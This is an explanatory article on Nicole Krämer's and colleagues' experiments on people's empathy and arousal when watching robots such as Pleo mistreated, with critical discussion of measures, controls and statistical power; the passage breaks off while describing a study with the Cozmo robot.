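# Nicole Krämer's research on empathy and emotional reactions toward robots

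## The question and the ways of measuring an answer

Nicole Krämer is a social psychologist at the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany who studies how people deal with robots, virtual characters and social media. In the early 2010s Krämer, Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and several colleagues tested whether people feel for a robot when they watch a person mistreat it. They used Pleo, a small toy dinosaur made by Ugobe that purrs when stroked and cries and struggles when handled roughly. In one experiment they measured viewers' feelings and bodily arousal, and in another they scanned viewers' brains. Both experiments bear on the wider question of whether people who react emotionally to a machine also believe it has a mind.

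Krämer came to robots through research on nonverbal behaviour. The curriculum vitae on the University of Duisburg-Essen's page *Prof. Dr. Nicole Krämer* lists psychology studies in Cologne, a doctorate in 2001 on the social and emotional effects of nonverbal behaviour, a postdoctoral thesis in 2006 on the social effects of "virtual helpers", and a professorship in Duisburg-Essen from 2007. In 2005 Krämer made a research visit to Jim Blascovich in Santa Barbara, whose theory Krämer's group later tested and found inadequate. The group tested it with the virtual character of Jonathan Gratch, whom Krämer visited in Los Angeles in 2008. Rosenthal-von der Pütten, who signed the earlier papers as von der Pütten, took a PhD at Duisburg-Essen and is now a full professor at RWTH Aachen University, according to GESDA's profile *Astrid Rosenthal von der Pütten* (2025).

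### Why the question came up

From 2009 to 2010 Krämer took part in SERA (Social Engagement with Robots and Agents), one of several EU-funded projects on "companions", robots or on-screen characters that would assist people at home, especially elderly people. SERA put a talking, rabbit-shaped robot called Nabaztag into households to chat about exercise, and recorded what happened. The robot often misinterpreted people. In one recording a participant picks up the keys to go out, the robot says its line about going swimming, and the participant corrects it twice, getting no reply the second time. The participants knew that the robot could not understand what they said, but they kept explaining themselves, sometimes at length.

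In 2011 Krämer, von der Pütten and two colleagues drew up a theoretical framework from this work. They asked whether designers should model interactions between people and robots on those between people, on those between people and dogs, or on something new. They answered that people have one set of social habits and use it everywhere, including when they talk to their dogs. Reactions to the same rabbit also differed a great deal between households, which an average can hide. The group guessed that people would probably not feel they were letting a robot down by ignoring it or leaving the house. They added that if people did feel sorry when such a relationship ended, that would raise ethical questions.

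The guess did not fit well with reports from elsewhere. In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, the Pleo video experiment, Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues pointed to anecdotal evidence that people grow attached to robots. They argued that a sensible discussion of what role robots should have in people's lives requires knowing how robots affect people emotionally. Chin, Haring and Kim (2023), in *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications*, mention soldiers who described damaged bomb-disposal robots as "injured" and destroyed ones as having "died". Such stories are hard to weigh because they come from the people who noticed something and reported it, and the words may be only a manner of speaking. The SERA grant paid for an experiment instead.

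### Cues or beliefs

In 1996, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass proposed the Media Equation, the thesis that people respond to media and computers socially, much as they respond to people. Nass and colleagues tested it by taking a known finding about how people treat each other, replacing one of the people with a computer, and running the study again. For example, people tend to be polite and rate someone more favorably when that person asks for the rating. In Nass's version, as von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2010) recount in *It doesn't matter what you are!*, participants worked with a computer and then rated it more favorably when that same computer asked the questions than when a second computer did.

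The participants in these studies denied treating computers socially and thought it would be inappropriate to do so, so Nass concluded that conscious belief could not be causing the behaviour. The explanation, called ethopoeia, is that cues such as speech, interactivity or a role that people usually fill trigger a well-learned social script before anyone considers where the cues come from. Reeves and Nass added an evolutionary claim, that the human brain developed when only humans behaved like humans. This claim is hard to test, and little of Krämer's work depends on it.

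If ethopoeia is right, people can treat a machine as if it were someone without believing that it is. Crying over a toy dinosaur would then not be evidence of any belief about it.

Blascovich's Threshold Model of Social Influence gives belief a much bigger role. In its simplest form, it holds that people respond socially when they believe there is a mind to respond to. The model combines how far people think a human controls the figure in front of them with how realistically the figure behaves. If they know a human controls it, they will respond socially even to a crude figure. If they know it is a program, they will respond socially only if it behaves so realistically that they cannot tell it from a figure under human control.

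Krämer's group tested the two accounts against each other. Eighty-three people in Los Angeles talked to Gratch's Rapport Agent, a virtual woman on a screen whose software detects a speaker's voice and movements and responds with nods. The figure asked them three recorded questions, the last about the biggest disappointment of their lives. Everyone interacted with the same program, but the researchers told half of the participants that the figure copied the movements of another participant in another room. Independently of what participants were told, the figure nodded for about half of them and only blinked, breathed and shifted posture for the rest.

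Belief affected only one of about twenty outcomes. People who thought they were dealing with a program felt somewhat more scared or ashamed afterward. Nodding affected three outcomes. People spoke nearly twice as many words to the nodding figure (226 against 119 on average), had a stronger sense of mutual awareness, and found her weaker and more naive, perhaps because she nodded at everything. Von der Pütten and colleagues took this as support for ethopoeia, with the amendment that more cues bring more response. The support is weaker than their title suggests. Chance alone would produce about one apparent effect in twenty outcomes, so the difference between three effects and one is small, and they concede that a lack of differences cannot strictly confirm the theory.

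*Does Humanity Matter?* (Appel, von der Pütten and colleagues, 2012) reports a second test, with 90 people and a bigger contrast in cues, between plain text chat and the virtual woman. As in the first test, the cues affected three outcomes and belief affected one. People who believed that they were dealing with a human scored higher on a scale of social presence (4.18 against 3.24 out of 7). Appel and colleagues suspect the wording, because the scale included a statement that the other "person" seemed conscious and alive, and they count this as a flaw in the instrument. For the question of minds, though, this difference may be the most interesting result in the paper, because what the researchers had told people affected their answers on a scale that touched on consciousness and almost nowhere else. One scale is limited evidence, but the result is what one would expect if social responses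 and beliefs about minds were independent of each other.

Neither experiment involved a robot, and nobody in them came to any harm. Whether pity works like politeness was still open.

### What "feeling for a robot" can mean

Empathy is an emotional response to another's apparent state that matches or fits that state. Empathic concern is the part of empathy that consists of feeling sorry for the other, as distinct from being distressed oneself. Tolj, Neef and Bruno (2026), in *Sympathy as a Lens for Human–Robot Interaction*, instead reserve "empathy" for feeling as another feels and use "sympathy" for feeling sorrow or concern for another. They follow an earlier critic who complained that many robot studies measure sympathy and call it empathy, for instance by asking participants how sorry they feel for the robot. The disagreement is partly about labels, but the warning is sound because people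 can pity a robot without sharing its pain.

Chin and colleagues make a more serious slip when they describe human empathy toward robots as the capacity to perceive robots as if they had mental and emotional states. By that definition, anyone who feels empathy for a robot has already attributed a mind to it, so studies can't test whether the two go together. Referring to a robot's *apparent* state avoids this problem, because a state can be apparent to someone who doubts that it is real.

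Suppose someone watches a person handle Pleo roughly while it cries. The viewer's palms may sweat, which is a sign of arousal that a slammed door could also cause. The viewer may feel sorry for Pleo, which is empathic concern. The viewer may also say that Pleo is in pain, but this is often a loose judgement about what Pleo feels, like those people make about cartoon characters. And the viewer may believe, after thinking it over, that Pleo has a mind and can really suffer. Psychologists use "mind attribution" for both the loose judgement and the considered belief, and sometimes for merely treating a thing as if it had a mind, so readers need to check which of these a finding of mind attribution refers to.

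People's ratings of a robot's consciousness do not always match how much compassion they think it deserves. Tolj and colleagues report a study by Küster and colleagues of people's reactions to YouTube videos of robot abuse. People rated an animal-like robot that opened a door as more conscious than a humanoid robot, but found the humanoid more deserving of compassion.

### The shock experiment

The closest precedent for the Pleo studies is *Robot Abuse* (2005), by Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues in Eindhoven. They wanted to find the limits of the Media Equation. They reasoned that if it held completely, people would be as cruel to robots as they are to people. So they borrowed Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter tells a participant to punish a learner's mistakes with increasingly strong electric shocks. Milgram's learner was an actor who received no shocks and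 pretended to suffer.

In Eindhoven, the learner was a robot with an expressive face, movable arms and a synthetic voice. The researchers told 20 students and employees of the university that the robot had a new emotional learning algorithm sensitive to electricity. Each participant taught it 20 word combinations and gave it a shock for every mistake, raising the voltage by 15 volts each time, up to 450. As the voltage rose, the arms shook harder and the loudspeaker played lines based on Milgram's script, including a plea to stop and a complaint that the robot's circuits could not handle the voltage. When a participant wanted to quit, the experimenter urged them to continue, up to three times.

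All 20 participants in Bartneck and colleagues' robot version of Milgram's experiment went to 450 volts. In the Milgram version they copied, 40% of participants did, and the average final shock was 315 volts. Bartneck and colleagues concluded that people have fewer concerns about abusing robots than about abusing people, and that this is a limit of the Media Equation.

The researchers compared their participants with Milgram's, from decades earlier and another country, and ran no human-learner group of their own. The gap between 40% and 100% is wide enough that this may not matter much. The bigger problem is how to interpret the voltage, which was the only thing they recorded. They mention that participants showed compassion for the robot and that urging was always enough to overcome it, but they did not measure the compassion, so nobody can tell how many of the 20 felt it or how strongly.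 Because everyone gave the maximum shock, the voltage also could not distinguish those who minded from those who did not. Obedience is a poor measure of feeling anyway, since 40% of Milgram's participants gave the top shock to someone they believed was human, and nobody concludes that they thought the man felt nothing.

Bartneck and Hu later published the shock experiment in *Exploring the Abuse of Robots*, together with a second experiment in which they asked people to "kill" a robot. Both experiments studied what people do to a robot, whereas Krämer's group studied what people feel when someone else mistreats one.

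### What each measure can show

Only questionnaires and interviews let a researcher ask people directly about their concern, judgements and beliefs. But people usually answer afterwards, may guess what the experimenter hopes to hear, and like to look good. Even a machine can prompt them to present themselves well. Von der Pütten and colleagues cite an experiment in which people described themselves more favourably after dealing with a talking head on a screen. Someone who has just watched a person torment a small crying toy also knows what a decent viewer is supposed to say. According to the ethopoeia account, people may also under-report their reactions, sincerely denying a social response they have just shown.

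Skin conductance, a measure of sweat-gland activity, avoids both problems. It follows a viewer's arousal from moment to moment, and few people can fake it. But it does not show which emotion the person feels, since pity, disgust, amusement and fright can all raise it. Noise can raise it too. If a cruel video is louder and faster than a friendly one, it may produce more arousal even in viewers who do not care about the robot, so researchers need to match the videos closely in volume and pace.

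In facial coding, trained observers or software score the movements of the face. This can distinguish a frown from a smile, but people also use facial expressions to communicate with others. In a 2007 study by Aharoni and Fridlund, which von der Pütten and colleagues describe, participants smiled more at an interviewer they believed to be human than at one they believed to be a computer, although their reported feelings did not differ. Someone watching a screen alone may feel a lot but show little, and a nervous laugh can be mistaken for enjoyment.

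The usual method of brain imaging is fMRI (functional magnetic resonance imaging), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. Chin and colleagues note that researchers can take such measurements while the video is still running, and that many consider them less open to bias than survey answers. But it is hard to infer a feeling from brain activity. In one experiment that they describe, a shock to the participant and a shock to the participant's romantic partner both activated the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. Activity in these regions does not necessarily mean empathy, because they are active in other states too. The same is true of the limbic structures, a group of regions including the amygdala that are involved in emotion and in much else. Similar activity for a robot and a human could mean that participants felt empathy with both, but it could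 also mean that the two videos were equally unpleasant to watch.

Behaviour is a useful measure because it can require some sacrifice. A person who refuses to hit a robot defies an instruction, and one who stops to help it gives up time. Chin and colleagues cite work linking empathic concern to greater hesitation before striking a robot. But people may also hold back because the robot looks expensive, or carry on because an experimenter tells them to, as in Eindhoven.

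In the Pleo video experiment, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues measured viewers' physical arousal and used questionnaires to identify the emotion behind it. Together, these methods can provide decent evidence that viewers felt concern for Pleo, but establishing that they believed it had a mind would also require asking them in a carefully worded question.

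## Feelings and bodily arousal while watching a robot being hurt

The Pleo video experiment appeared online in November 2012 and in the *International Journal of Social Robotics* the following year. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues showed people two short videos, one of a person being kind to Pleo and one of a person torturing it. They expected the torture video to arouse viewers more and make them feel worse.

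Forty people took part, according to the International Communication Association's press release *Humans feel empathy for robots* (2013). Menne (2020) explains in *Facing Social Robots*, a dissertation that later reused the format, that each video lasted a minute and consisted of five ten-second scenes separated by a black screen. In the friendly video, a hand strokes Pleo's neck and body, and Pleo purrs and wags its tail. In the torture video, the same hand wraps Pleo's head in plastic, batters its body and strangles it with a makeshift noose, according to The Verge's *The robots are coming, but will we love them?* The hand also hits Pleo's head on a table. Pleo flails its limbs and makes what Bushwick, in *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, calls crying and choking noises. Rosenthal-von der Pütten told The Verge that the team chose Pleo because it was fairly cheap and had lifelike sounds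 and tail movements.

Every participant watched both the torture video and the petting video, so the researchers could compare each person's reactions to the two. Half of the participants had spent ten minutes with Pleo before watching, while the rest had never seen it. The study therefore had a 2×2 design, with video type varied within participants and prior contact varied between them.

The researchers recorded skin conductance and heart rate while participants watched the videos. Afterwards, participants rated their positive and negative feelings, the video, the robot and their empathy with it. They also filled in questionnaires on loneliness, sociability and their general tendency to empathise.

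Participants' skin conductance was higher during the torture video than during the friendly one. After the torture video, they reported more negative and fewer positive feelings, expressed empathic concern for Pleo and were more likely to attribute feelings to it. Ten minutes of earlier contact with Pleo, gender and personality made no difference to these responses. Menne reported no change in heart rate. That doesn't necessarily contradict the skin conductance result, because close attention tends to slow the heart while arousal tends to speed it up.

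According to the press release, the study measured bodily arousal because people often struggle to put their emotions into words or find it strange to report emotions about a robot. The two measures agreed: viewers said they felt worse, and their sweat glands responded too. This suggests that they were not just being polite to the experimenter, but it doesn't show what they were responding to.

### Violence, noise or pity

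The blows, sudden movements or choking sounds in the torture video could have caused the arousal, rather than Pleo's apparent suffering. Viewers might also have worried about the person hitting Pleo. In the group's later brain-scanning study, one participant said she had felt sympathy during a video of a box being beaten because the torturer seemed to hurt her own hand.

The 2013 experiment did not compare Pleo with a box, a human or an animal. Without an object for comparison, nobody can say how much of the arousal came from watching violence of any kind. The experiment also can't show whether people respond to Pleo much as they would to a person, as the Media Equation holds, because it had no human victim.

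The questionnaires help, but some of their scales measure more than their labels suggest. Menne, who reused them, gives examples of the statements. One scale combines pity for the robot with anger at the torturer, and a person can be angry at the torturer without feeling anything for the robot. Another scale, for empathy with the robot, includes the statement that the robot did not feel anything, scored in reverse. A viewer who pitied Pleo but was sure that it felt nothing would therefore get a lower empathy score than one who pitied it just as much but was less sure. This is a problem for testing whether feeling for a robot goes with believing it has a mind, because believing that the robot can feel already raises the empathy score.

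### Ten minutes with Pleo

Prior contact had no detectable effect, but each group had only about 20 people. A study of that size would miss a difference of half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call medium-sized, about two times in three. The result therefore rules out only a very large effect of ten minutes' acquaintance.

Ten minutes is also a short time. The anecdotes about attachment that prompted the experiment concern people who had lived or worked with a robot. The Verge points out that the experiment covered only first reactions to a robot on a screen, so nobody knows how they would develop over time. A brief meeting may have opposing effects, making Pleo more familiar but also revealing how limited its repertoire is. The result does suggest that people don't need to know a robot to be bothered by its mistreatment, since participants who hadn't met Pleo beforehand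 reacted too.

The null result for personality has a different weakness. Menne suggests that the participants may have been too alike, since nearly all were sociable, not lonely and high in empathy. In Menne's own experiment with 243 people, none of these traits predicted how much viewers' feelings or faces changed between the videos either. That is better evidence, though most participants were students at one university.

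### Frowns and smiles

In *Faces of Emotion*, Menne and Schwab (2018) used questionnaires and also filmed the faces of 62 people watching videos of Pleo. They coded their expressions with the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of every visible movement the facial muscles can make. They also changed the design so that each participant saw only the friendly video or only the torture video, which made it harder to guess that the researchers were interested in the contrast.

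The questionnaire results matched the earlier ones. Viewers of the torture video also lowered their brows more often, a movement common in anger and sadness. This makes it less likely that the earlier participants reported distress only because the comparison prompted them to, or that the arousal was simply excitement. The frowning could still reflect pity, disgust, or dislike of an unpleasant noise.

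Smiles were less informative. Viewers raised the corners of their mouths in both conditions, so Menne and Schwab concluded that the movement does not necessarily indicate positive feeling.

### Switching the robot off

The first experiment in Menne's dissertation bears most directly on the doubts about violence and noise. Menne used three robots: Pleo; Reeti, a talking robotic head with a movable face and no limbs; and a Roomba, the disc-shaped vacuum cleaner. Each participant watched a friendly video and a torture video of one of these robots. For half of the participants, the robot was switched on and reacted to what was done to it. For the rest, it was off and stayed still and silent.

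Menne tried to keep the treatment the same for all three robots. In the friendly videos, someone stroked, tickled, kissed and "fed" the robot and rubbed it with a massage ball. In the torture videos, someone kicked and punched it and strangled it with a plastic bag and a cable. Reeti was too expensive and delicate to have its head banged on a table, so Menne dropped that scene. Of the 243 participants, 218 had usable recordings of their faces, and each minute of recording took 20 to 60 minutes to code.

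| Average response to the torture video | Pleo | Reeti | Roomba | Robot on | Robot off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 6.68 | 6.04 | 4.29 | 6.05 | 5.29 |
| Pity for robot and anger at torturer (5 to 25) | 18.38 | 17.79 | 15.04 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Negative rating of the video (6 to 30) | 19.67 | 17.25 | 14.11 | 18.18 | 15.84 |
| Number of times viewers lowered their brows | 1.45 | 1.02 | 0.50 | 1.29 | 0.70 |

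Viewers lowered their brows about as often when the Roomba was tortured (0.50 times on average) as when it was treated kindly (0.48). For Pleo, the average rose from 0.29 during friendly treatment to 1.45 during torture. This is probably the best evidence in these studies that viewers were reacting to the victim and not just to the violence, since violence alone should have made them frown more at the Roomba's torture too. It isn't conclusive, because strangling something with a neck may look more brutal than wrapping a cable around a plastic disc, even when the scenes are carefully matched.

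The robots' crying and struggling added to viewers' reactions but were not necessary for them. Averaged over the three robots, brow lowering rose from 0.38 in the friendly video to 1.29 in the torture video when the robot was switched on, and from 0.28 to 0.70 when it was switched off. Nearly half of the increase therefore remained when the robot lay silent and still.

The three robots behaved differently when switched on. Pleo could cry, and Menne programmed Reeti to moan and grimace, but the Roomba only drove about with a green light and the usual noise of a vacuum cleaner. Menne calls all of this emotional expressivity. Yet there was no clear sign that switching the robot on made less difference to viewers' frowns for the Roomba than for the other two. This weakens the case that viewers were responding to distress in particular, since any noise and movement might have had some effect.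 Settling the question would require showing viewers a robot that makes equally loud but cheerful sounds while a person hits it.

The friendly videos count somewhat against the noise explanation. Viewers smiled about twice as often at a robot that responded to affection as at one that did not (1.95 against 0.91 times), so the extra sound and movement made them frown during the torture videos and smile during the friendly ones. Their reactions fitted the robot's apparent state, as empathy requires. During the torture videos, they also smiled about once each, whether the robot was on or off. When it was off, they smiled slightly more often than they frowned.

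Participants reported about as much pity and anger when the robot lay motionless as when it reacted, though women reported somewhat more for the reacting robots (18.43 against 16.75). The robot's expressiveness also did not affect how much worse people felt overall than before the experiment. Empathy scores, however, were higher for robots that were on (21.50 against 18.08, on a scale from 7 to 35), but did not clearly differ between the friendly and torture videos. A high score on this scale is therefore not a sign of pity, since people can share a robot's apparent pleasure as well as its apparent pain.

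The feelings were fairly mild. On a scale of negative emotion from 10 to 50, people scored 18.88 on average after watching Pleo's torture, about four points higher than at the start of the session. The rise was about one and a half points for the Roomba. People found the video unpleasant, but few of them can have been badly upset.

### How much appearance matters

In a 2009 web study that Menne describes, Riek and colleagues showed people film scenes in which characters mistreat robots and asked how sorry they felt for the victim. Viewers felt sorrier for the human-like robots than for the mechanical-looking ones. However, the scenes differed in what happened to each robot, so the events may have mattered as much as the robot's appearance.

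Using more closely matched scenes, Menne found that reactions to the Roomba differed from reactions to Pleo and Reeti, which differed little from each other. Participants rated the video of Pleo's torture more negatively than Reeti's, but their sadness, pity, empathy and frowning did not reliably differ between the two. The animal-like Pleo got at least as much sympathy as Reeti, which has a more human face. Sympathy seems to depend on whether the robot resembles a living thing at all.

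Appearance and behaviour mostly had separate effects. The main exception was dislike of the robot, which Menne measured on a scale from 3 to 21. Participants disliked Pleo about half as much when it was on as when it was off (4.48 against 8.65), but disliked the Roomba only slightly less when it was on (9.46 against 10.53). All three robots were small and harmless-looking, and Menne cautions that rounded bodies and big eyes may bring out the care people give to infants.

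Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, tested a wider range of robot shapes. The uncanny valley is the hypothesis that people find almost-human figures creepier than plainly mechanical or fully human-like ones. The researchers asked whether this creepiness would stop people from caring when someone abused such a robot. They recruited 201 people online, with an average age of about 44, and showed each person one of three videos, each about 35 seconds long. In the first, a person breaks the legs off a six-legged "spider" robot one by one. In the second, people repeatedly knock over a two-legged robot by kicking and pushing it. In the third, people hit, shove and taunt a robot made by Unitree. Software analysed the viewers' faces through their webcams.

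Viewers reported more anger about the two-legged robot (4.19 on average) and the Unitree robot (4.12) than about the spider (3.04). They also reported the most guilt about the two-legged robot (3.46), followed by the Unitree robot (3.15) and the spider (2.70), but only the difference between the two-legged robot and the spider was statistically reliable. The software detected an average of 0.42 brief expressions of anger per viewer during the two-legged robot's video, compared with 0.06 for the Unitree robot and 0.01 for the spider. An average of 0.42 means that more than half of the viewers must have shown none.

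Yang and colleagues conclude that human-like features make viewers protective of robots and that slight uncanniness may even strengthen this response. The first claim is plausible and fits Menne's results, but there is very little evidence for the second. Viewers found the two-legged robot more spine-tingling than the other two, but did not rate it as reliably eerier or less human than the Unitree robot. Each robot also suffered a different kind of abuse, and only one was taunted, so viewers may have been reacting to how nasty the people were. The study had no friendly video as a baseline. The Unitree robot's appearance is also unclear, because the paper describes it as a humanoid when explaining the design and as four-legged when reporting viewers' comments.

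Those comments show what the anger was about more clearly than the averages do. Many viewers of the two more lifelike robots condemned the people in the video. One was angry at how people treat things that cannot fight back, and another thought that someone who wants to mistreat a robot probably wants to mistreat people too. Neither view requires the robot to feel anything. But some viewers compared the abuse to torturing an animal, while others insisted that a machine deserves no more protection than a toaster.

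Viewers of the spider video tended to discuss it as a technical matter, such as whether the robot could adapt to shorter legs, or as damage to property. Several were still bothered by it and seemed embarrassed about their reaction. "I did irrationally feel bad for it," one wrote. Another felt a bit sad "for some reason", despite saying that the robot was not real and had no feelings. Yang and colleagues do not count how many people answered like this, but even a few such answers show that a person can feel sorry for a robot while denying that it feels anything.

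## Brain responses to the mistreatment of robots and humans

Krämer's group worked with the Erwin L. Hahn Institute in Essen on a second experiment, which used a brain scanner. It added human and inanimate victims, which the Pleo video experiment had lacked. Fourteen people watched videos in which someone treated a woman, Pleo or a box either affectionately or violently. Bushwick mentions that the woman wore green, like the robot and the box, presumably so that colour would not affect the comparison.

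In the friendly videos, someone petted, tickled and fed Pleo and gave the woman a massage, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Neuroscience Explores Why Humans Feel Empathy for Robots*. The violent videos included shaking, dropping and suffocation with a plastic bag. Participants answered survey questions afterward.

*Neural correlates of empathy towards robots* (2013), a short conference paper by Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Schulte and colleagues, gave the first results. The full paper, *Investigations on empathy towards humans and robots using fMRI* (2014), appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior*, with Krämer as the last of eight authors. The group found similar activity in limbic structures whether participants watched Pleo or the woman, and concluded that both caused similar emotional reactions. But violence toward the woman produced a stronger response than violence toward Pleo, which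 the group interpreted as greater empathic concern for her. In the survey, participants also reported some empathy for Pleo and more for the woman.

### Affection or violence

Accounts of the experiment disagree about which videos produced similar brain activity for robots and humans. The abstract of the 2013 paper reports it for the violent videos, while the following month's press release, *Humans feel empathy for robots*, reports it for the affectionate ones. Smithsonian Magazine reports it for both, and the highlights of the 2014 paper use the word "overall".

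In all the accounts, the woman's abuse produced the stronger response. Researchers who later cited the experiment also report that the difference appeared in responses to the violent videos. Cross, Riddoch and colleagues (2019), in *A neurocognitive investigation of the impact of socialising with a robot*, locate it in the right putamen, a structure deep in the brain. Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, locate it less precisely, in the right limbic system. Most likely, affection toward Pleo and affection toward the woman produced no detectable difference. Violence toward either of them activated many of the same regions, but the woman's mistreatment activated at least one of them more strongly.

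Other researchers who cite the experiment do not always report this difference. The review *Can You Activate Me?* cites it as showing no difference in activity in areas of "emotional resonance" between violence toward a robot and violence toward a human. Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026) write in the introduction to *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain* that the experiment found a difference for violence, but in the discussion they write that it found none for either kind of video.

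### The green box

The box was there to show how viewers' brains respond when someone mistreats a thing that cannot suffer. If Pleo's mistreatment had produced more brain activity than the box's, the difference could have been a response to Pleo's apparent pain. But according to The Verge, Rosenthal-von der Pütten acknowledged that brain activity did not differ significantly between the box videos and the others.

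Rosenthal-von der Pütten suspected a flaw in the design because one participant had sympathised with the hand hitting the box. Rosenthal-von der Pütten planned to replace the human torturer with a disembodied hammer in future studies, and told The Verge that the main interest had been the comparison between human and robot anyway.

The explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't show that viewers felt empathy for the robot. If they felt empathy for a hand that hit a box, they may also have felt it for a hand that hit Pleo, and the experiment would then have had no working control. If the box did work as a control, the scans showed no difference between responses to a robot's apparent suffering and responses to rough treatment of an object. Either way, the brain activity common to the videos of Pleo and the woman could have come from something all the videos shared, such as a moving hand and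 the expectation of a blow.

Some press coverage claimed more than the evidence supports. Smithsonian Magazine concluded that the mind interprets the robot as human-like "in a way that it doesn't for, say, a rock". That claim depends on the comparison with the box, which showed no significant difference. The surveys are better evidence of sympathy for Pleo than the scans are. Menne also found that viewers frowned more at Pleo's torture than at a vacuum cleaner's, which provides some of the evidence that the comparison with the box did not.

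### What limbic activity can reveal

Even a clear difference in brain activity between Pleo and the box would not have shown which emotion viewers felt. To infer a feeling from activity in a brain region, researchers need to know how often the region is active without that feeling. Suppose a region is active in 80% of the moments when people feel empathy and in 60% of the moments when they don't. If a viewer is equally likely to feel empathy or not, seeing the activity raises the probability of empathy from 50% to only 57% (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6)). These numbers are invented, but they are reasonable for a region involved in as many functions as the amygdala.

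Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues interpreted amygdala activity in one experiment as part of an emotional reaction like the one people have to a human, and in a later one as a sign of rejection. Each interpretation depended on the task and on what participants said or chose. The later study, *Neural Mechanisms for Accepting and Rejecting Artificial Social Partners* (2019), analysed scans of 21 people looking at pictures of robots, humans and "artificial humans", photographs of people altered to look unnaturally smooth and grey. Participants rated the pictures and chose which of two figures they would rather receive a gift from. They liked the artificial humans less than one would expect from how human they looked, and activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that helps people judge what things are worth to them, dropped in the same way. During the choices, the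 amygdala was more active when the two figures were closer in appeal. Participants with a stronger version of this pattern accepted fewer gifts from androids and artificial humans, so the researchers linked the amygdala to rejecting such figures. However, a correlation across 21 people is weak evidence, and the pictures didn't show anyone being harmed.

The putamen is also hard to interpret. Cross and colleagues describe it as involved in processing emotion, but it is better known for helping to control movement. The extra activity for the abused woman may well reflect concern for her, as the survey answers suggest, but its location alone cannot establish that.

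### Why finding no difference does not show sameness

With only 14 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between responses to Pleo and responses to the woman. Each participant watched both, so a standard test subtracts each person's response to Pleo from their response to the woman and checks whether the average difference is far enough from zero to be statistically significant. The effect size is that average divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

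At the usual 5% significance level, an experiment with 14 people has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.81 standard deviations. This is roughly (2.16 + 0.87) / √14, where 2.16 is the threshold for significance and 0.87 is the margin needed to exceed it 80% of the time. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.8 large. If the true effect were 0.5, the experiment would miss it about 60% of the time.

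| Number of people | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection | Possible true effect if the measured difference is exactly zero |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.81 | up to 0.58 in either direction |
| 26 | 0.57 | up to 0.40 in either direction |
| 39 | 0.46 | up to 0.32 in either direction |
| 200 | 0.20 | up to 0.14 in either direction |

The right-hand column uses the ordinary 95% confidence interval. If 14 people responded equally strongly on average to Pleo and to the woman, the true difference could still be more than half a standard deviation. The figures also overstate how well brain imaging can detect real differences, because an fMRI analysis usually tests thousands of locations and researchers have to set a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms.

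To show that two responses are practically the same, researchers would need to decide beforehand the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the true difference is smaller. With a limit of 0.2 standard deviations, this would take more than 200 people, and scanning that many is very expensive.

The small sample affects the positive result too. With 14 people, a measured difference has to reach at least 0.58 standard deviations to count as significant, so significant differences tend to be overestimates. Participants probably responded more strongly to the abuse of the woman than to the abuse of Pleo, but the true difference may be smaller than the measured one.

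### Cut hands and pricked faces

Suzuki and colleagues used electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp and tracks brain activity from one millisecond to the next but locates it poorly. Fifteen people saw photographs of a human hand or a robot hand of the same basic shape. In some, a knife or similar object cut a finger, and in others it lay a short distance away.

Painful pictures produced a larger response than harmless ones from 500 to 650 milliseconds after they appeared, whether the hand was human or robotic. From 350 to 500 milliseconds, the difference was clear only for human hands. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to take a robot's perspective. However, the direct comparison between the effects for humans and robots was not statistically significant (p = 0.079), so they advise caution. The cuts did raise both the pain participants attributed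 to the hand and their own discomfort more when the hand was human, according to their ratings.

The similar later response faces the same objection as the similar limbic activity. Participants never saw a knife cutting a glove or a loaf of bread, so they may have been responding to a blade damaging something, whatever it was. There was also a difference in the opposite direction at around 300 milliseconds, when injured robot hands produced a larger response than injured human hands. The researchers attributed this to how odd a robot hand cut by a knife looks.

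Chin and colleagues tested more people and a wider range of robots. They showed 39 students photographs of ten human and ten robot faces, with or without a needle piercing the skin or casing. They measured brain activity only in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, using near-infrared light to estimate blood oxygen near the surface. Participants rated human faces as being in more pain than robot faces, but their measured brain activity did not differ significantly between the two.

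The brain measurements failed to distinguish humans from robots, but they also failed to distinguish faces with a needle from faces without one. If a measure can't detect the difference between an injured person and an unharmed one, its failure to separate humans from robots reveals very little about empathy. Chin and colleagues say the apparent conflict between what people said and how their brains responded needs more research, and they note that relevant activity may lie outside the area they measured.

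Participants gave human faces higher pain ratings than robot faces, but the gap was the same with or without a needle, so the needle raised the ratings equally for both. In a preliminary online survey, 63 people supplied words for what each face was feeling. "Pain" was the most common answer for pricked faces of both kinds, with 179 uses for robots and 167 for humans. The question implied that a robot could feel something, though people also answered "broken" 35 times for the robots.

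With 39 people, the study had a better chance than the Pleo scans of finding a medium-sized difference. (Chin and colleagues write that they could detect a medium effect of 0.05, evidently a misprint for 0.5.) But they measured 20 channels and corrected for the number of tests. At the strict threshold of 0.0025 that they cite, the smallest effect the study had an 80% chance of detecting rises from 0.46 to about 0.66.

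They did find one pattern common to humans and robots. People who described themselves as easily distressed by others' troubles showed more activity in part of the left prefrontal cortex when they saw pricked faces, whether human or robot, and less when they saw unharmed ones. Scores for empathic concern showed no such link. If the pattern holds up, the shared brain response to hurt humans and robots may have more to do with people's own discomfort than with sympathy for the victim.

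### Five days with a robot

In the earlier video experiment, ten minutes with Pleo had made no detectable difference to viewers' reactions. Cross and colleagues allowed much more time, scanning 26 students before and after each took home Cozmo, a palm-sized toy robot with an animated face, for five days. The students played with it for a little over three hours on average. In the scanner, they watched a woman or Cozmo appear to receive painful or pleasant electrical stimulation through wires attached to the head. Cozmo expressed pain by, for example, rolling quickly backwards with its eyes tilted down and its arms raised.

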